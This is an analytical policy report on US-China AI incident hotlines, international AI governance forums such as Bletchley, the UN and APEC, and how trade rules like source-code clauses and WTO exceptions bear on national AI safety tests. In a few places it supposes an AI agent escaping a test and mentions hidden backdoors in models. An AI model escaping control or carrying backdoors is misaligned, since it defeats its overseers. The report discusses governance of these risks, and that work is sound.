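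Leaders first used the Washington-Moscow hotline in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when they exchanged about 20 messages. After Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, Washington used the hotline to explain why American aircraft were flying towards it, because Moscow could see the planes but didn't know their purpose. A warning about an escaped AI agent would similarly explain an alarming event before the other side guessed at its cause.

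The comparison with the hotline fails because leaders have less direct control over AI. The hotline connected leaders who commanded the weapons they were discussing, whereas an AI incident is more likely to begin inside a company, and the president may be among the last to hear of it. Leaders can reassure each other about their intentions, but they would need engineers to supply most of the facts.

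The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 dealt with accidents more directly. American and Soviet warships had been following each other closely, and some had collided. The two governments agreed that their ships would keep clear of each other, use common signals and avoid simulated attacks, such as aiming guns at a passing vessel. Naval officers also met regularly to discuss incidents, even through most of the hostile early 1980s. Dangerous encounters became less common.

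The AI channel has no equivalent rules of conduct. The United States and China have agreed to tell each other about incidents but have not agreed on what their laboratories must do to prevent them. Enforcement would also be harder than at sea, where an admiral could discipline a reckless captain and both crews could usually see what had happened. AI company employees are not under military orders, and the best record of an AI agent's actions may be in the company's own files.

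Godek and Elmgren take the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, between the United States and China, as a model for AI. They argue that the two governments can sustain talks when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides find the talks useful. The 1998 agreement is probably a better guide than either Cold War agreement because it involves the same two governments.

But their record in emergencies is poor. According to Elmgren and Koh, China did not answer American calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline after US forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after a mid-air collision near Hainan in 2001. China also cancelled several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022.

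### Are the talks worth having?

Neither country has promised to change how it develops AI. Harjani expects little effect on competition, since companies on both sides will keep seeking an advantage. The United States tightened controls on AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

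Supporters of dialogue disagree about whether the lack of commitments is a problem. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. The industry analyst Paul Triolo hopes for red lines on issues such as cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander think both aims are premature. They want technical experts to exchange methods regularly without bargaining, and advise against seeking even shared norms at this stage.

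Their approach would make talks easier to sustain, because neither side could withhold its cooperation to win a concession. But the two governments can't follow it completely if they want a working incident channel. They would need to agree at least on what counts as an incident and what a notice should contain, and those agreements would be shared norms, though weak ones.

The sceptics' best-supported worry is that one side will go silent in a crisis. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University replies that a channel requires only that both sides recognise shared vulnerabilities, not strategic trust. His argument is persuasive for the country under threat, because a government whose hospitals are losing supplies has a strong reason to answer the phone. In 1999, by contrast, Beijing could express its anger by not answering. The country where the incident began has less reason to call, because a warning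 could expose a secret model or embarrass a leading company. The channel is therefore more likely to fail because that country sends no warning than because the threatened country doesn't answer.

Each government could also use the talks to gather intelligence, which some former American officials consider a benefit. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, argued in July that dialogue shows Washington where China is going with AI and where it is succeeding or failing. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that Chu also spoke of understanding China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them.

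Chu gives American hawks a good reason to support the talks, but also gives Chinese officials one to be careful in them. Beijing could respond by sending diplomats who know few technical secrets, which would repeat the mismatch in Geneva. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Both governments could then send engineers with less risk that they would reveal secrets.

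## What have wider international forums agreed about AI?

Only two governments take part in the talks on the incident channel, although an AI accident could hurt people in any country. Since 2023, other governments have discussed AI in a growing number of forums. Some include both the United States and China, while others consist mainly of one of the two and its partners.

The table starts with the forums that include both rivals. APEC, the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, has 21 member economies around the Pacific. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU.

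| Forum and date | Who agreed | Who did not | Strongest commitment | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including both rivals | No major power present | Work together to identify the risks of frontier AI | An international scientific report |
| Seoul summit, May 2024 | Ministers from 27 countries and the EU | China | Work out thresholds for severe risks | Company safety plans, but no common thresholds |
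| Paris summit, February 2025 | About 60 signatories, including China and the EU | United States, Britain | Cooperate on open, inclusive and trustworthy AI | A fund for AI in the public interest |
| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including both rivals | No major power present | Voluntary cooperation on access, skills and trust | Next summit due in Switzerland in 2027 |
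| UN panel and Global Dialogue, August 2025 | All UN members, by consensus | United States, in a later vote on the panel's experts | A yearly scientific report and a yearly discussion | Panel appointed in February 2026 |
| APEC, November 2025 and 2026 | All 21 members | None | Encourage members to address misuse | Yearly progress reviews |
| G7 Hiroshima process, October 2023 | Seven rich democracies and the EU | China is not a member | Voluntary code of conduct for developers | Company reports since 2025 |
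| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | Ten first signatories, including the EU, the United States and Britain | China took no part | Binding duty to protect human rights when using AI | More signatures, but too few ratifications by the end of 2025 |
| Network of AI safety institutes, November 2024 | Nine countries and the EU | China is not a member | Share research and test models together | Joint tests and a new name |
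| World AI Cooperation Organization, proposed July 2025 | China and its partners | United States | Share AI know-how and coordinate rules | Chinese partnerships with 28 countries |

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In the statement Britain brokered at Bletchley Park, the signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intentionally or not, but they did not promise to limit those models.

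Governments agreed to support a shared scientific assessment, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 100 experts contribute, including nominees from some 30 governments. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The experts review what AI can do and how well safeguards work, but they do not recommend policies, which makes it easier for rival governments to support the work. Even so, the United States backed only the first edition.

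In Seoul, ministers planned to work out, in time for the Paris summit, the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe. China attended but did not sign. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu, made a more definite promise not to develop or release a model at all if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. Zhipu thus accepted a stricter text than the one its government did not sign. But each company sets its own thresholds and so decides how strict its promise is.

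The Paris declaration did not include the governments' thresholds. France had broadened the agenda to include jobs, energy use and AI for public services, and US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. The United States refused to sign because it objected to heavy regulation, and Britain refused because it wanted more practical detail on global governance and more attention to national security.

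A year later, both signed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. India focused the summit on spreading the technology's benefits. Leading companies promised to publish data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, rejected global governance of AI at the summit, but his government could still sign the declaration because everything in it was voluntary.

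### The argument over the United Nations

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI and, a few months later, a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI skills. Each government supported the other's resolution, and both passed without a vote. In August 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue is due to meet first in Geneva in July 2026 and then in New York in 2027. The panel may summarise evidence but not prescribe policy, and neither body deals with military AI.

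The Trump administration opposes both. Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". When the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and warned that authoritarian governments could influence such bodies. The United States also has a commercial reason to be wary, because countries with no frontier developers could form a majority and press for limits that fall mainly on American companies.

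These objections are serious when applied to a UN regulator, but weaker against a panel that can only write reports and a dialogue that can only host discussions. The United States can still argue that advisory bodies tend to gain power over time, but staying away gives it less influence over whether that happens.

China wants the UN to be the main forum for AI governance because every member state has a seat there. Sing Tao Daily's *APEC深圳峰會成果文件磋商啟動 中方強調AI應普惠全人類* (2026) reports that Chen Xu, a former Chinese ambassador to the UN who chaired APEC's senior officials in 2026, said AI should benefit all humanity and not belong only to particular countries or groups. A Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times (2026) accuses Washington of promoting global rules that would permanently disadvantage other nations.

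The case for equal representation is sound, since AI affects even countries that don't build it. Equal representation also suits Beijing, which can expect support in the General Assembly from many governments that want cheap technology and resent American export controls. And a UN that respects national sovereignty is unlikely to interfere with how China regulates AI at home.

Poorer countries complain that others often consult them only after writing the rules. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a UN advisory body looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. Seven countries had joined all of them, while 118, mostly poorer ones, had joined none.

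GCSP observes that India and much of the Global South judge AI governance largely by who gets access to frontier models and on what terms. A government that joins late may find that the text covers model testing in detail but has little about access. Consulting nearly 200 countries from the start would take longer, but it can still be done fairly quickly. The UN appointed a scientific panel less than 18 months after agreeing to one in principle in September 2024.

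### Forums mainly on one side

The G7's Hiroshima process produced a more detailed text than any of the summits. Under its voluntary code of conduct, developers should test models before and after release, report the models' limitations and protect their weights. Since 2025, companies have been able to publish answers to a common set of questions about how they follow the code. About 20 organisations did so in the first round, including several leading American laboratories. Customers can compare the answers, but nobody checks them independently.

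The Council of Europe convention is the only one of these agreements that would create binding duties under international law. The Council's members negotiated it with non-member countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan. Governments that ratify it must make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They do not have to apply it to national security, and they can choose how to deal with private companies. It is also less relevant to extreme risks because it focuses on harms such as discrimination and unfair decisions by public authorities.

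The network of AI safety institutes does the most practical work on testing. Its founding members are Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU. Their specialists have tested the same models together, including AI agents, to learn why evaluators get different results. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, calling it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, but they continued testing with American participation.

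China has been building its own relationships. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025, and Xi promoted the idea at that year's APEC summit, as Business Recorder reported. In July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at its annual AI conference in Shanghai, according to Asia Times. These partnerships are better evidence of demand for Chinese technology than of support for Chinese rules, because a government can accept training and inexpensive models from Beijing and still vote as it likes at the UN.

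### APEC and the Shenzhen texts

APEC is the best recent test of what the two rivals will accept together with other countries, because its leaders adopt texts by consensus and discuss AI and trade at the same meeting. The EU, India and Brazil are not members.

APEC leaders adopted their first joint plan for AI in Gyeongju, South Korea, on 1 November 2025. Trump had already left, and a photograph in Reuters' *Asia-Pacific leaders call for shared trade benefits as Apec summit wraps up* (2025) shows Bessent in his place. The plan, APEC's AI Initiative for 2026 to 2030 (APEC, 2025), encourages governments to review their readiness for AI, train workers and officials, and attract investment in data centres and electricity. South Korea also decided to set up and fund a regional AI centre.

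The leaders' AI Initiative calls for AI to be secure and reliable but does not use the words "safety" or "risk". Three months earlier, however, APEC's digital ministers had called for a prudent approach to risks involving safety, trust and reliability, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025).

China hosted APEC in 2026. In July, APEC's digital ministers met in Chengdu and issued a statement acknowledging the risk of "the deliberate misuse of AI and other emerging technologies" (APEC, 2026). They expressed "deep concern" only about online scams. They also encouraged governments to support open-source models whose developers take strong security precautions, an approach that suits both China's leading laboratories and poorer countries.

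The next day APEC held a forum on AI in the same city. APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026) connects AI with digital trade more directly than the ministers did, calling cross-border data flows "critical to AI development". The title of APEC's own account, *AI Forum Shifts Focus from Breakthroughs to Adoption* (2026), sums up its priorities.

China hoped for more at the leaders' summit in Shenzhen in November. According to EconoTimes' *China’s APEC AI Proposal Puts Safety and Digital Access on Summit Agenda* (2026), China proposed a statement that would combine safe and trusted AI with wider use in health care, education and energy. AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026) reports that two days before the summit ended, Chen said members had reached an "important consensus" on AI.

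The APEC leaders' declaration, the Shenzhen Outlook of 19 November, contains one sentence on the dangers of digital technology. In the published English text (APEC, 2026), leaders encourage governments to deal with online fraud, data leaks and the "deliberate misuse of digital and emerging technologies" by people who mean harm. This covers a criminal who uses AI to attack a hospital, but not an AI system that escapes from a test without anyone intending it. The leaders did not commit to testing models or reporting incidents.

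The same sentence differs in the Chinese version, APEC's *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望* (2026), which refers to the misuse of "artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies", almost exactly the ministers' wording from July. In the English version's chapter on innovation, AI appears only in the title of the 2025 AI Initiative. A year earlier, the leaders had named AI directly in their APEC declaration from Gyeongju.

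Nobody has publicly explained the change. The drafters may have wanted to avoid choosing between "AI" and Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". American officials may also have wanted to keep the leaders away from anything that resembled AI regulation. Or the Chinese version may follow an earlier draft. APEC works in English, so its committees will use the vaguer wording.

The leaders also endorsed a separate statement on technology and jobs (APEC, 2026). Like China's proposal, it covers uses in health care, education and energy, but the only safety it mentions is safety at work. If the statement resulted from that proposal, the other members accepted the part about using AI and dropped the part about safeguards.

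The Shenzhen Outlook is more supportive of digital trade. Leaders promised to keep cooperating on privacy, consumer trust and "facilitating the flow of data across borders". They said they would "advance paperless trade and cross-border e-commerce" and welcomed a new digital trade framework for 2027 to 2030.

In the most significant sentence of the framework, which APEC (2026) published in English, the members "support a moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions" and recognise the importance of including such provisions in trade agreements. The United States and China, which had joined separate duty-free pacts in the spring, therefore endorsed the same principle in November, as did Indonesia, which had joined neither pact.

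The APEC sentence won't restore the WTO moratorium by itself. Supporting a moratorium is weaker than promising to charge no duties, and APEC members only "note" the efforts by some of them to make one permanent. The WTO also needs the consent of India, Brazil and Türkiye, which are not in APEC.

Members encourage one another to make their privacy systems work together, and they mention APEC's Cross-Border Privacy Rules, which let companies obtain a certificate showing that they protect personal data. The United States has long promoted this system, and China has never joined it. Both could accept the text because certification is voluntary. The framework does not mention AI. It also does not restrict data localisation or protect source code, two subjects that negotiators had to drop from the E-Commerce Agreement.

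Under the final clauses of the Chinese text of APEC's *亚太经合组织贸易数字化合作框架（2027－2030）* (2026), governments are to cooperate on a "voluntary, non-binding" basis that takes account of their own capacity and priorities. APEC's trade committee will monitor progress and report every year. These reports may embarrass a government that does nothing, but no other member can bring a case against it.

Trump's and Xi's remarks in Shenzhen help to explain why the AI text is so thin. Trump vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI (Castillo and Kurtenbach, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, 2026). Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on AI security and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Trump has been willing to discuss AI incidents with Xi directly, so he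 seems to object mainly to rules made by a larger group.

### Do larger groups agree on weaker texts?

On the whole, the texts with more supporters contain weaker commitments. The only binding treaty in the table began with ten signatories, and the most detailed code for developers came from the G7. The texts from Paris and New Delhi had far more supporters but committed them to much less.

The number of countries in a forum explains less about its wording on AI than it seems to. The 28 countries at Bletchley included the United States and China and still referred to catastrophic harm, while APEC's 21 members adopted an English text in Shenzhen whose sentence on misuse does not mention AI. APEC's membership has not changed since 1998, so new members cannot explain why its wording has changed since Gyeongju. American policy is a more likely cause. The Biden administration supported joint statements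 on frontier risks, while the Trump administration has resisted anything that might lead to global regulation.

The groups also grew larger during the same years that American policy changed, so the effects of size and policy are hard to separate. A small group's text is not necessarily strict, either. The Council of Europe's negotiators obtained a binding treaty partly by leaving out national security, where governments least want outside limits. The UN, with 193 members, agreed on no limits but created two permanent bodies.

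### From safety to growth and access

The summits have changed subject, as their names show, from safety at Bletchley to "action" in Paris and "impact" in New Delhi. The G7 wrote a code for developers in 2023, but in 2025 it issued a statement on "AI for Prosperity". APEC is weaker evidence of this trend because it has always been an economic forum.

Governments still work on AI safety, but most of this work now happens in smaller groups, where poorer countries have little or no say. Specialists continue to discuss safety in the network of institutes and the *International AI Safety Report*, and the United States and China took it up again in talks with each other in 2026.

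Those countries have gained something from the change, since many of them had asked to discuss access to AI. The Belt and Road Portal reports that Thailand's digital minister, Chaichanok Chidchob, told the Chengdu meeting that the important thing was for every economy to take part in the digital future, not which one moved faster. But access also makes safety more pressing for these countries. A hospital in Thailand that runs an open-weight model on its own computers needs to know whether the model is secure, and few governments can afford to test one themselves. Kenya is the only African country among the founding members of the network that does such testing.

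## Where do AI safety rules and digital trade rules conflict?

Trade treaties can limit what a government may demand from the developer when it tests a foreign AI model. Some treaties restrict access to source code. WTO rules also limit tests that favour local companies or obstruct trade more than necessary. A government may set aside its trade obligations to protect its security, but the United States and WTO panels disagree about who decides when this is justified.

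### Source code clauses

A source code clause bars a government from demanding a foreign firm's source code as a condition of market access. Its main purpose is to protect trade secrets. An official who receives a firm's code could pass it to a local competitor, and the firm might never be able to prove it.

The clause in the CPTPP probably came from Japan, according to Intellectual Property Watch's legal analysis, *TPP Article 14.17 & Free Software* (2015). Japan had long worried that its electronics makers would have to reveal their software. The later version in the USMCA covers more software but has an exception for regulators (Global Affairs Canada, *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*).

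| | USMCA, Article 19.16 | CPTPP, Article 14.17 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | A government may not demand "the transfer of, or access to," a foreign owner's source code before it allows the software to be imported, distributed, sold or used | The same rule in almost identical words |
| Algorithms | Protected if the source code expresses them | Not mentioned |
| Software covered | Any software that a person of another party owns | Only "mass-market software", and none used for critical infrastructure |
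| Regulators and courts | May obtain code for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding" | No general exception in the article; courts may order disclosure in patent disputes |

The USMCA exception may not cover a routine audit of every new model. *Comment to USTR on USMCA Review* (2025), by the American consumer group Public Citizen, argues that the exception allows redress only after someone has documented harm. A regulator may also struggle to justify an investigation without first seeing the code.

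The text is less restrictive than this criticism suggests. It does not require suspicion of wrongdoing, and it lists inspections and examinations as well as investigations. A regulator could argue that examining one named model before its release is a "specific" examination. The developer's government could reply that a demand on every developer is general, and is the condition of sale that the article forbids. No panel has ruled on this, so a government that plans routine audits of source code takes a legal risk.

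Whether the CPTPP's source code article covers an AI model depends largely on whether the model counts as mass-market software. A public chatbot probably does, while a model that a developer adapts for one bank probably does not. The 2015 analysis called the article's exclusions "rule-swallowing" and counted regulatory compliance among them. This overstates the exclusions, because the article lets a government require changes to source code, which is different from letting it read the code. A government could still rely on the treaty's general exceptions, but it would have to show that it needed the code.

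Neither clause mentions model weights. Weights do not fit the ordinary meaning of source code, because programmers do not write them. A developer could argue that they are an algorithm, which the USMCA defines as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result". The USMCA governments could settle the question in their current review of the agreement. ICPA lists a side letter on source code and model weights among the possible changes, but it found no published government text containing a comprehensive American or Mexican proposal on digital trade.

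Many safety tests don't conflict with source code clauses because they need neither code nor weights. For example, an evaluator can use the same interface as customers to ask a model to plan a cyberattack. The clauses are more of an obstacle when the evaluator wants to look for a hidden backdoor or check how the developer's safeguards work.

Under the EU's AI Act, authorities can request the source code of a high-risk AI system only if they need it to check compliance and other tests and documents have proved insufficient. China objected to an earlier version of this power at the WTO in March 2022 and asked the EU to remove it. The EU replied that authorities would have to give reasons for each request, and that this balanced safety against intellectual property. A last-resort rule like this is more likely to survive a trade case than a demand for every developer's code, because the government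 can show that it tried less intrusive methods first.

### How WTO rules treat a safety test

The WTO has separate rules for goods and services, and an AI model can fall under either. A model inside a car or a medical scanner comes under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT), which covers product requirements and the tests that check them. Under the agreement, governments may regulate for safety, national security and other aims, but they must treat foreign products no worse than domestic ones and restrict trade no more than their aim requires.

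A chatbot that customers reach over the internet is more likely to be a service. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) normally requires each member to treat all other members' suppliers alike. But a member must open its market to foreign suppliers, and treat them as well as its own, only in sectors where it has promised to. These promises are modest for services that rely heavily on AI, according to Sheng Lu Fashion's *2025 World Trade Report* (2025), a summary of the WTO's annual report.

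Most of the promises date from the 1990s or early 2000s, so it is often unclear whether they cover a new product. In 2009 the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeal court, ruled that China's promise on distributing sound recordings included online distribution. By the same reasoning, a promise on computer services might cover a subscription to an AI model, but no WTO panel has ruled on this.

A government can justify breaking a GATS rule if its measure is necessary for an aim such as protecting public order, health or safety, and is applied without arbitrary discrimination. The United States failed to meet the second condition in 2005, after Antigua and Barbuda challenged American laws against online gambling. The Appellate Body accepted that the laws were necessary to protect public morals. But the United States had not shown that they applied equally to American companies, some of which appeared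 free to take online bets on horse races. A government that exempted local AI models from a safety test could lose for the same reason.

It is also unclear whether the TBT rules apply to standalone software. Lachmann (2025), in *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements?*, found that governments in the past sometimes answered complaints about digital rules by denying that the TBT Agreement covered those rules. South Korea, for example, said that a standard for mobile internet software belonged under the GATS. Governments have not raised such objections recently, and the EU notified its draft AI Act to the TBT Committee in 2021. This suggests that members accept AI laws as a subject for the committee, but their acceptance would not bind a panel.

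*Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (2024) finds potential for conflict between the EU AI Act's bans on certain AI systems and both WTO agreements. A ban is easier to challenge than a testing requirement because the developer cannot change the system to comply. These potential conflicts may not amount to breaches, however, and the EU could still rely on the exceptions.

### What mutual recognition would require

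Under mutual recognition, countries accept each other's tests even if their laws differ. An American laboratory could check a model against Japanese requirements, and Japan could accept the result without repeating the test.

Japan would first need to trust the laboratory. Governments usually establish this trust through accreditation, in which an independent body checks a laboratory's methods and staff. Accreditation is difficult for frontier models because evaluators can get different results from the same model, depending on how they prompt it and which tools they let it use. The countries would therefore have to agree on testing methods as well as a list of dangers.

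They would also have to agree on how long a result stays valid. A laboratory can test one electric kettle and assume the next thousand are the same, but a developer may change a model several times a year. A small update might need only a partial retest, while a new ability to control other software might need a full one. The laboratory would also have to keep some test questions secret, since a developer that knew them could train its model to pass.

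WTO rules encourage governments to recognise foreign test results and certificates but do not force them to. Under the TBT Agreement, governments are to accept foreign test results where possible, if they are satisfied that the foreign procedures are as reliable as their own. The GATS requires a government that recognises one country's certificates to give other countries a fair chance to show that theirs deserve the same treatment. Japan could accept American results and reject Chinese ones, but not solely because of the laboratory's nationality. However, the GATS article refers to certificates for suppliers, so it is uncertain whether it covers a certificate for a single model.

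International standards could provide a common method. The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI had 40 participating members in 2024, including American and Chinese bodies, but few from Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Companies can be certified under its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for how they manage AI, but certification does not show whether a particular model is dangerous. The legal advantage of following a standard is also limited. Under the TBT Agreement, a product regulation based on an international standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade, but this presumption does not cover testing procedures.

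### The security exception

A government that cannot justify its test on safety grounds may turn to national security. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main agreement on goods, lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must either concern nuclear materials, arms or military supplies, or be "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The GATS has a similar exception for services, and the E-Commerce Agreement adopts both.

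Members disagree about whether the words "it considers" also apply to the list. If they do, no panel may question a government's declaration of an emergency; otherwise, a panel can check whether the emergency exists.

A WTO panel first ruled on this in April 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Ukraine had complained that Russia was restricting Ukrainian goods crossing its territory to Kazakhstan and other countries. Russia argued that the panel had no power to review a security measure. The panel disagreed and held that it must decide objectively whether there was an emergency, which it defined as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state.

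The panel left the choice of measures mostly to the government. Russia only had to state its security interests in good faith and show that its restrictions were plausibly connected to them. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine had plainly become an emergency by 2014. Neither side appealed, and WTO members adopted the ruling.

The United States lost several similar cases in December 2022. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye had challenged its 2018 tariffs on steel and aluminium, which it defended by arguing that excess production worldwide threatened industries its security depended on. The panels found that an emergency in international relations had to be at least comparable to war in its gravity, and that excess production did not qualify. Another panel that month rejected an American security defence of a rule requiring goods from Hong Kong to be labelled "China".

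These rulings have no legal force. The United States appealed them to the Appellate Body, which has had no judges since 2020 because Washington blocked their appointment. The WTO cannot adopt a ruling under appeal, so the cases remain unfinished.

Under both Trump and Biden, the United States has maintained that each state alone may judge its own security. On this view, a panel can only note that a government has used the security exception. American officials argue that trade lawyers in Geneva cannot assess military threats and that no government would let them. A country that suffers losses could still seek compensation.

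The panels' reading fits the text better, since the list of circumstances would have little purpose if each government could decide for itself whether they existed. An American negotiator warned in 1947 that too broad an exception would let countries disguise commercial measures as security measures. But the American argument about politics is strong, because the United States kept its steel tariffs after panels ruled against them, and a panel is unlikely to make any major power give up a measure it considers vital.

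The United States has been less accepting of other countries' security claims. According to Lachmann, India argued that some of its telecoms rules fell outside the TBT Agreement because they served national security. The United States replied that the agreement lists national security among the aims it covers. The two American positions are compatible, because India was disputing the agreement's scope and had not invoked Article XXI. But they show that a government may view security claims differently when its own exporters are affected.

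The USMCA and the CPTPP are closer to the American view because their security exceptions do not list the circumstances in which they apply. A government could therefore defend an AI test on security grounds more easily under those treaties than under WTO rules. At the WTO, a general fear that someone might misuse a model would probably not count as an emergency, though a serious AI-enabled attack by another state might.

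### A national test for foreign models

Suppose New Zealand requires foreign frontier models, but not domestic ones, to pass a national safety test before anyone can sell access to them. A Chinese developer and an American developer both object. New Zealand belongs to the CPTPP and has joined the interim arrangements for the E-Commerce Agreement, but it has no free trade agreement with the United States. This example leaves aside New Zealand's other trade agreements with China.

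In the table, "settled" means that a treaty's text or an adopted ruling answers the question. "Opinion" means that lawyers can reasonably disagree.

| Question | Likely answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Can the developers bring a WTO case themselves? | No, only their governments can | Settled |
| Would the test itself break the E-Commerce Agreement? | No, the agreement has no rule on source code or equal treatment | Settled |
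| Does the CPTPP protect Chinese or American developers directly? | No, neither country is a member | Settled |
| Could they use a subsidiary in a CPTPP country? | Perhaps, if the subsidiary owned the software | Opinion |
| Under the GATS, may New Zealand test these two models and exempt a Japanese one? | Not without a valid exception or fair recognition of Japan's tests | Settled, if the models are comparable services |
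| Must it also treat foreign and domestic models alike? | Only if its promise on computer services covers AI models | The rule is settled; the coverage is opinion |
| Would safety justify testing foreign models alone? | Probably not, if domestic models pose the same danger | Opinion, with support from the gambling case |
| Would the WTO security exception apply? | Probably not without a grave international crisis | Opinion; Washington would leave this to New Zealand |

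Even after it takes effect, the E-Commerce Agreement would give China very few grounds to challenge New Zealand's test. New Zealand would have to publish its requirements by the time they applied, except in an emergency. It could charge a testing fee, although China might challenge a fee charged only on foreign models as a disguised customs duty. The text published by the WTO also requires governments to "endeavour" to ensure the safety of goods and, where applicable, services, which New Zealand could cite in defence of its test. The United States could not use the agreement because it has not joined.

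A Canadian developer would have a stronger case than either of the others because Canada is in the CPTPP, which requires equal treatment of foreign digital products. Canada could object that New Zealand tested Canadian models but not local ones. New Zealand might answer that a subscription is not a digital product, since the customer never receives the program. If the test required source code, Canada could also invoke Article 14.17, as long as the model counted as mass-market software.

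Under the GATS, China and the United States would have the same rights. Their best argument would be that the law singles out foreign models. New Zealand could reply that it has no frontier developers of its own, so the law gives no local company an advantage. That defence would weaken if a company in Auckland adapted an open-weight model into a powerful product and sold it without a test.

New Zealand could avoid most of these problems by testing every model above a certain level of capability, wherever it came from. China and the United States could still complain that the test was slow, expensive or unnecessary, but they would find it much harder to show discrimination.

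The words "before anyone sold access" also leave a gap. If the Chinese developer published its weights, New Zealanders could download and run the model without buying access. The American developer, which sells subscriptions, might complain that the test fell mainly on it. New Zealand could extend the test to local companies that host open-weight models, but it could not easily enforce it against individuals who run them at home.

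### Complaints against AI and cybersecurity laws

Governments have raised many such complaints in WTO committees, where they can question each other's laws without starting a legal case. According to eTrade for all, the WTO's 2025 annual report counted 80 concerns focused on AI. Lachmann found only 47 concerns about digital products in the TBT Committee by mid-2025. The counts probably differ because they cover different committees and use different definitions.

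All but one of Lachmann's 47 cases involved China, the EU or the United States. The United States raised a concern 25 times, China 21 times and the EU 18 times, sometimes about the same law. China had to answer 19 of the concerns and the EU 16, but the United States only three. Lachmann suggests this is partly because the United States has fewer comprehensive digital laws to complain about.

China initially made eight points in its complaint about the AI Act. It objected to source code access and called the definition of an AI system too broad. It later questioned the certification procedures and the size of the penalties. The EU explained its choices and noted that its definition overlapped with the OECD's. The final definition remained broad. Lachmann concludes that the EU gave clarifications but took little input from others.

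The United States and the EU have had no more success with China's cybersecurity laws. Between 2017 and November 2025, members raised China's Cybersecurity Law 26 times and its Encryption Law 27 times. Lachmann sees no sign that China was willing to change these measures. Repeated complaints at least force a government to keep defending its law in front of other members.

In 2026 China criticized a proposed revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act that would let the EU designate countries as posing cybersecurity concerns. China warned that the draft might break WTO rules (Feng 2026, *China Raises Concerns Over EU Cybersecurity Act Revision and Industrial Accelerator Act*). In June it told the WTO's services council that the EU was relying on "non-technical risks" in 18 sectors, according to Kanth.

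China's point about fairness is reasonable, because a company can't fix its nationality as it can a security flaw. But a technical test may not detect everything that worries the EU, such as the risk that a home government will order the supplier to install a harmful update after its equipment has passed.

### Safety and protectionism

People who want strong AI laws worry that trade rules will be used to strike those laws down. A trade panel will ask a regulator to prove in advance that examining a model is necessary, but the regulator may not know what to look for until it has examined the model. A small country might also weaken a bill after a large trading partner threatens it, and the public might never learn why.

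Exporters have the opposite worry, that a government can call almost any requirement a safety rule. A foreign company may then have to reveal secrets or wait months while a local competitor sells freely. A law that restricts trade in this way can also serve a real safety purpose. The IPU, the global organisation of national parliaments, discusses AI rules together with non-tariff barriers but accepts that such measures serve legitimate aims such as safety and cybersecurity.

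The record so far supports the exporters' worry more than the regulators'. Several governments have adopted or proposed rules that restrict suppliers because of their country of origin. Lachmann found that no complaint about digital trade in the WTO's committees had become a formal dispute, and the EU adopted its AI Act despite China's objections. But the EU is a large market with many trade lawyers, and a smaller country might not withstand similar objections. The broad GATS exceptions should protect a test that applies equally to everyone. Source code clauses pose a more serious risk to safety laws because they can prohibit a government from demanding code even when it demands the same from local companies.

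### How shared tests help both fields

A developer that wants to sell in 20 countries may have to pass 20 tests. Each one costs money and delays the launch, which hurts a start-up more than a large laboratory. If the countries accepted a common test, the developer could enter all 20 markets with one set of results, and smaller countries would get an assessment they could not afford to carry out themselves.

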